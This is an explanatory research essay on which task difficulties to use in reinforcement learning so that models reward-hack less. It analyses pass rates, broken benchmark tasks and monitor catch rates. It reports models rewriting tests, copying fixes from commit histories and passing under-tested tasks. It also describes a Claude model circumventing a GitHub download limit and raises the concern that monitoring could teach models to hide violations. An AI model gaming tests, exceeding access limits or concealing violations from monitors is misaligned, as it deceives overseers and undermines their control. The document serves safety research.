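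## Which task difficulty to train on

Until outsiders can examine a representative sample of training tasks, the only evidence for choosing any level of difficulty comes from small experiments, audits of public benchmarks and arithmetic. A developer who worries that hard tasks teach models to break rules could train on easier tasks, remove tasks that have no honest solution, adjust measured pass rates to account for violations, use easier tasks to prepare the model for hard ones, or keep the hard tasks and check them most closely. These options can be combined, but some risk losing more capability than others.

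### Easier tasks

*We need to RL less*, which took up 1a3orn's argument in August 2026, proposes training on tasks that a model passes in about four attempts on average, though the number four is a guess. It argues that training at the limit of a model's ability leaves no slack, so training removes anything that doesn't help the score, including whatever good values the model had before.

The table shows what a developer would gain by moving from tasks that take 64 attempts to easier ones. It assumes that the model rewrites the tests in 1% of its attempts and that this works 95% of the time.

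| Pass rate p | Learning signal p(1 − p) | Gain from rewriting the tests | Share of successes that come from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (1 in 64) | 0.015 | 0.93 | 38% |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.90 | 16% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.70 | 3.7% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.9% |

Most of the improvement in the last column comes before the pass rate reaches 25%. Many published curricula target a 50% pass rate, so they already avoid the worst of the problem, and their tasks are easier than those the post proposes. The proposal would therefore mainly affect developers whose tasks have pass rates near the 2–3% floor.

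Targeting a 50% pass rate doesn't remove the problem, though. Most of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs on their easiest problems, which had a starting pass rate of 49%, still broke the implied rule against replacing the test function.

Most objections to the proposal were about capability. One reader asked what would make up for the capability lost. Another had asked Anthropic's Claude Fable how a video game mechanic worked. The model found no explanation online, so it got around a GitHub download limit, fetched 84 megabytes of the game's decompiled source and reported the answer. The reader thought people would never give up this kind of persistence. The example also shows how close persistence is to rule-breaking, since a download limit is arguably an implied constraint.

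A third reader asked whether anyone had compared training on easy tasks, with pass rates of about 25%, and hard ones, with pass rates of about 1.5%, and used made-up numbers to show why it matters. Suppose each easy task adds 0.00001 points to a capability index and 0.000001 to a "misalignment index", while each hard task adds 0.0001 to both. To gain one point of capability, a developer needs either 100,000 easy tasks, which add 0.1 to the misalignment index, or 10,000 hard ones, which add 1. A developer willing to pay for ten times as many tasks would then get the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. The reader called this a conjecture and saw no practical way to test it.

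The assumption that a hard task teaches ten times as much as an easy one is doubtful. Per attempt, the learning signal at a 25% pass rate is about 12 times as large as at 1.6%. Hard tasks do leave more room for improvement, but the difference is smaller. If a developer drops tasks once their pass rate reaches 70%, a task that starts at 1.5% can gain 68.5 points, about 1.5 times the 45 points that a task starting at 25% can gain. Skills learned on hard tasks may carry over to more new problems, which could widen this gap, but there is little evidence on this.

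The post's author replied that a model that hacks less might be useful enough to offset the loss, but did not know whether this is true. Wong and colleagues' results support the idea a little. Models trained on their easiest set performed about 4% better than those trained on the hardest, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and doubling the length of the easy runs barely changed performance. But they tested only one small model, and every problem had a loophole. With a secure grader, training on the hard problems might have produced better performance.

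Training only on easier tasks also carries a risk that the proposal ignores. The model described earlier rewrites tests only when its chance of honest success falls below 9.8%. If every training task has a pass rate of 25% or more, this model never cheats in training, so training doesn't discourage it from cheating when a user later gives it a harder task.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Removing broken tasks shouldn't reduce a model's capability, because the model can't learn anything honest from them. But it is difficult to identify them without also throwing out good hard tasks.

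Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks, of which 5% are broken, and lets a model try each one 64 times. The model never passes the 50 broken tasks, and it also fails all 64 attempts on 10% of the 950 sound ones, which is 95 tasks. That leaves 145 unsolved tasks, and 50 of them, or 34%, are broken. If a share b of the pool is broken and the model never solves a share u of the sound tasks, the broken share of the unsolved tasks is

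b / (b + (1 − b)u)

The share of broken tasks among those the model fails rises as the model improves. If the model fails only 2% of the sound tasks, its failures consist of 19 sound tasks and 50 broken ones, so 72% are broken. A developer who keeps choosing tasks the model can't yet solve will end up training mostly on broken ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from a benchmark of 500 real software repairs. o3 had failed to solve these problems consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. This share falls between the 34% and 72% of the earlier examples. The 82 flawed problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark, even though three experts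 had approved each problem before it was included. The 138 audited problems are not quite the same as the unsolved tasks in the examples, since o3 solved some of them some of the time.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict. One problem was to make a code-analysis tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called get_annotation, which wasn't in the description, so any solution that didn't use this name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

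FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by experts, also had many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. By these counts, about 43% of the problems in the three lower tiers had errors, compared with 38% in Tier 4, the hardest. Harder problems were therefore not more likely to be faulty. Faulty problems accumulate among the unsolved ones mainly because models solve the sound ones.

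1a3orn's *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* uses both benchmarks to show how easily a careful developer can build a task that a model can pass only by cheating. If the grader is secure, such tasks only waste computation, so removing them matters most when a developer doubts the grader.

The easiest way to remove broken tasks is to drop every task the model never solves. In the example, this removes 95 sound tasks along with 50 broken ones, and those sound tasks are the ones a stronger model would need next. A blind second solve, which one of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, keeps the hard tasks but takes an expert's time for each one. Interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

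AI systems can reduce this work. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, and flagged 286. AI agents then examined each flagged task in its code repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it.

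Some broken tasks accept incomplete fixes because their tests cover too little of the requested feature. The agents found this flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. These tasks have high pass rates, so a developer who examines only unsolved tasks will miss them. They also reward a model for leaving work unfinished, which breaks an implied constraint.

A model can also pass tasks whose tests or descriptions are unfair. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so it failed about 144. The agents counted about 170 broken tasks, not including the roughly 30 with weak tests. Even if all the model's failures were among these 170, it passed at least 26 of them. Some passes may have been lucky guesses. Others may have come from memory, as on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required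 a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. No rule forbade this, but a developer who trusted the pass rate would have kept the task as hard but fair.

Deliberate cheating also hides broken tasks. If a model cheats successfully in 1% of its attempts, it has a 47% chance of passing a broken task at least once in 64 attempts. About 24 of the 50 broken tasks in the example would then no longer count as unsolved and would look like sound but very hard tasks.

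### Pass rates without violations

A developer can avoid this mistake by leaving violations out of the curriculum's pass rate. For example, a monitor could read the attempts, and the developer could compute the pass rate only from those it doesn't flag. The next table assumes that the model cheats in 10% of its attempts, that cheating always works, and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. The catch rates, 65% on software repairs and 89% on contest problems, are the best that the *ImpossibleBench* monitors achieved.

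| True pass rate | Measured without a monitor | Measured with a 65% catch rate | Measured with an 89% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (impossible) | 10% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 11.8% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 55% | 51.9% | 50.6% |

The correction matters little when the true pass rate is 50%, which is another advantage of moderate difficulty. On an impossible task, a monitor that catches 65% of violations still leaves the measured pass rate above the 2–3% floor, so the task stays in training. The monitor has to catch about 82% of violations to bring the measured pass rate below 2%.

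A developer who only wants to know whether a task has an honest solution needs to check only the passing attempts. On the task with a true pass rate of 2%, that means reading seven or eight transcripts out of 64, and one honest pass is enough. With so few to read, a person or a strong model could review them carefully. The review also has to look for copied solutions. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a model might search for a solution online or check out future commits, meaning later versions of the project that contain the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories. The article doesn't say whether the instructions banned this, but the constraint was at least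 implied.

Using correct pass rates doesn't reduce capability, since it changes only which tasks the developer selects. Training can still reward violations on those tasks unless the developer also withholds the reward from flagged attempts. If 1a3orn is right about desperation, even this may leave some of the inclination to cheat.

### Hard tasks by way of easier ones

A developer who wants to train on tasks with a pass rate of zero first needs another way to raise the model's ability. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several ways in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model received a list of connections between numbered points and had to find the path from a centre point to the end of one branch. On graphs with ten branches of ten points each, it never found the path, and ordinary training with Dr. GRPO left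 its pass rate at zero.

Three more sophisticated methods also failed. One rewarded individual steps that improved the chance of success, but no step appears to improve that chance when every attempt from every intermediate step fails. Another estimated progress using a second model, and the third encouraged varied answers so that at least one might succeed. With all three methods, the model learned an easier version with three branches of three points, which it could already solve about 20% of the time.

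Prakash and Buvanesh then mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five points, and the model learned to solve the large graphs with no change to the algorithm. Training on the five-by-five graphs alone raised accuracy on the large graphs to about 65%, and the mixture raised it to about 85%. So a developer might be able to leave out the hardest tasks at first and add them once the model starts to solve them honestly.

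Graphs that were too easy didn't help. When the extra graphs had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then guess. When the branches had only two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. In both cases the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the mixture. But a mixture of all four kinds of graph worked, so a developer may not have to know in advance which difficulty is right. Prakash and Buvanesh point out that they studied one puzzle and that the result may not extend to mathematics or programming.

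Their puzzle had no loophole, so the study doesn't show whether a model taught this way breaks fewer rules. It does show that a developer can reach hard tasks without a long period in which only a violation earns a reward. The drawback is that when a loophole is present, hacking starts earlier if tasks go from easy to hard, as Deng and colleagues found. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the difficulties throughout training, which may avoid this, but nobody seems to have tested their mixture with a loophole.

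Developers can also use simulation to choose the order of the problems. Deng and colleagues sort each attempt as correct, hacking or other, and their simulator learns from past runs how the outcomes on one problem change behaviour on the rest. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict when hacking would take over in eight new set-ups with a four-billion-parameter model. Its median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up. In real training, the orders chosen with the simulator also improved performance on the task. The simulator also identified the problems that contributed most to hacking, which a developer could remove. The main limitation is that a simulator trained on one loophole may predict little about a loophole that nobody has noticed yet.

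### Hard tasks with the most checking

The strongest reason to keep hard tasks is that success on easier ones doesn't show whether a model obeys the rules or just takes the likeliest route to a reward. On a task that the model usually solves, obeying the rules and getting the reward go together. Training can separate rule-following from reward-seeking only on tasks where breaking a rule would help. On this view, a developer should keep the hard tasks and spend most of the checking on them.

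How much a hard task can teach about a rule depends on what happens to a violation that gets caught. Suppose that training adjusts a single number that sets the violation rate h, and that the grader catches every violation. The push on that number is

h(1 − h) × (reward for a violation − average reward for an honest attempt)

If a caught violation earns zero, the difference in brackets is −p. On a task with a pass rate of 2%, a caught violation then earns almost as much on average as an honest attempt, so training barely discourages it. If the grader also subtracts a penalty m, the difference is −(m + p), which is large on every task. In the table, the violation rate is twice as high on the harder of the two tasks, roughly the increase that Thaman measured between standard and hard versions.

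| Task | Push against violations, zero reward | Push against violations, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate 50%, violation rate 5% | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| Pass rate 2%, violation rate 10% | 0.002 | 0.092 |

With zero reward for violations, the easier task discourages them about 13 times as strongly as the hard task. With the penalty, the hard task discourages them slightly more strongly, and its advantage would grow to a factor of 12 if the violation rate on the easier task were only 0.5%. GRPO's extra weight for rare outcomes would increase that advantage further. So the argument for giving hard tasks the closest checks holds only if the developer penalizes violations or rewards honest reports of failure. The violation rates here are invented for illustration, and the figures cover learning on the task itself, not whether the rule carries over to new tasks.

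Checking successes also takes less work on hard tasks, because there are fewer of them. Without violations, 64 attempts produce one or two successes at a 2% pass rate and 32 at a 50% pass rate, so a developer can examine each success on the hard task about 25 times as closely for the same effort. But penalizing violations in failed attempts would require a monitor to read every attempt. False alarms also do more harm on hard tasks, because a group of attempts may contain only one honest success, and rejecting it leaves the model none to learn from.

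Comparing copies of a model trained at pass rates of about 2% and 50% would test 1a3orn's desperation argument. It would also test this view if the grader penalized the violations it caught. If the copy trained on hard tasks then broke fewer rules on new tasks with an open loophole, that would be good evidence for keeping hard tasks. The test should include both stated and implied rules, since a model could learn to obey the stated ones and still ignore the implied ones.

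No experiment so far makes this comparison, and the closest ones give little support for training on hard tasks with checks in place. Wong and colleagues found that models hacked less when trained on easier problems, even with a monitor. This is some evidence against using hard tasks in training, but the study didn't test how the models would behave on harder problems afterwards. Golechha and colleagues trained models on very hard problems, and the models cheated despite stated rules. However, the graders rewarded the cheating, so the result shows the danger of hard tasks without checks and doesn't tell us the effect of hard tasks with them. Azarbal and colleagues provide slight evidence in favour, because training on honest solutions under an unchanged prompt reduced cheating, but their problems were very easy.

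Closer checking could also teach models to hide violations. Deng and colleagues cite this as a reason to choose a safer curriculum in advance instead of adding a monitor to the reward. The incentive to hide violations would be greatest on hard tasks, where a model gains the most from an undetected one.

### What developers are known to do

Companies rarely publish their curricula, so most of what is known comes from Barber and Denain's interviews. One interviewee suggested a mix of pass rates in which the 0% tasks become learnable later, so that the model reaches hard tasks through easier ones. Another said that tasks should build on similar skills. The failure of the two-branch graphs suggests that models can't learn the hard tasks if the easy ones teach the wrong skill.

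Developers also look for tasks with no honest solution, either by having a second solver attempt them blind or by using AI judges like those used for the Beam model. OpenAI's two audits covered benchmarks, so they don't show how the company screens its training tasks.

The main defence against violations seems to be a better grader. 1a3orn quotes Sara Price of Anthropic as saying that the company has mainly defended against reward hacks by strengthening its training environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking an environment against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". The interviews mention no developer who lowered difficulty to reduce cheating or concentrated checks on the hardest tasks. Developers have said little publicly about whether they correct pass rates for violations before choosing tasks. Some inspect successful solutions for gaps in the tests, which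 would give them the information to make that correction.
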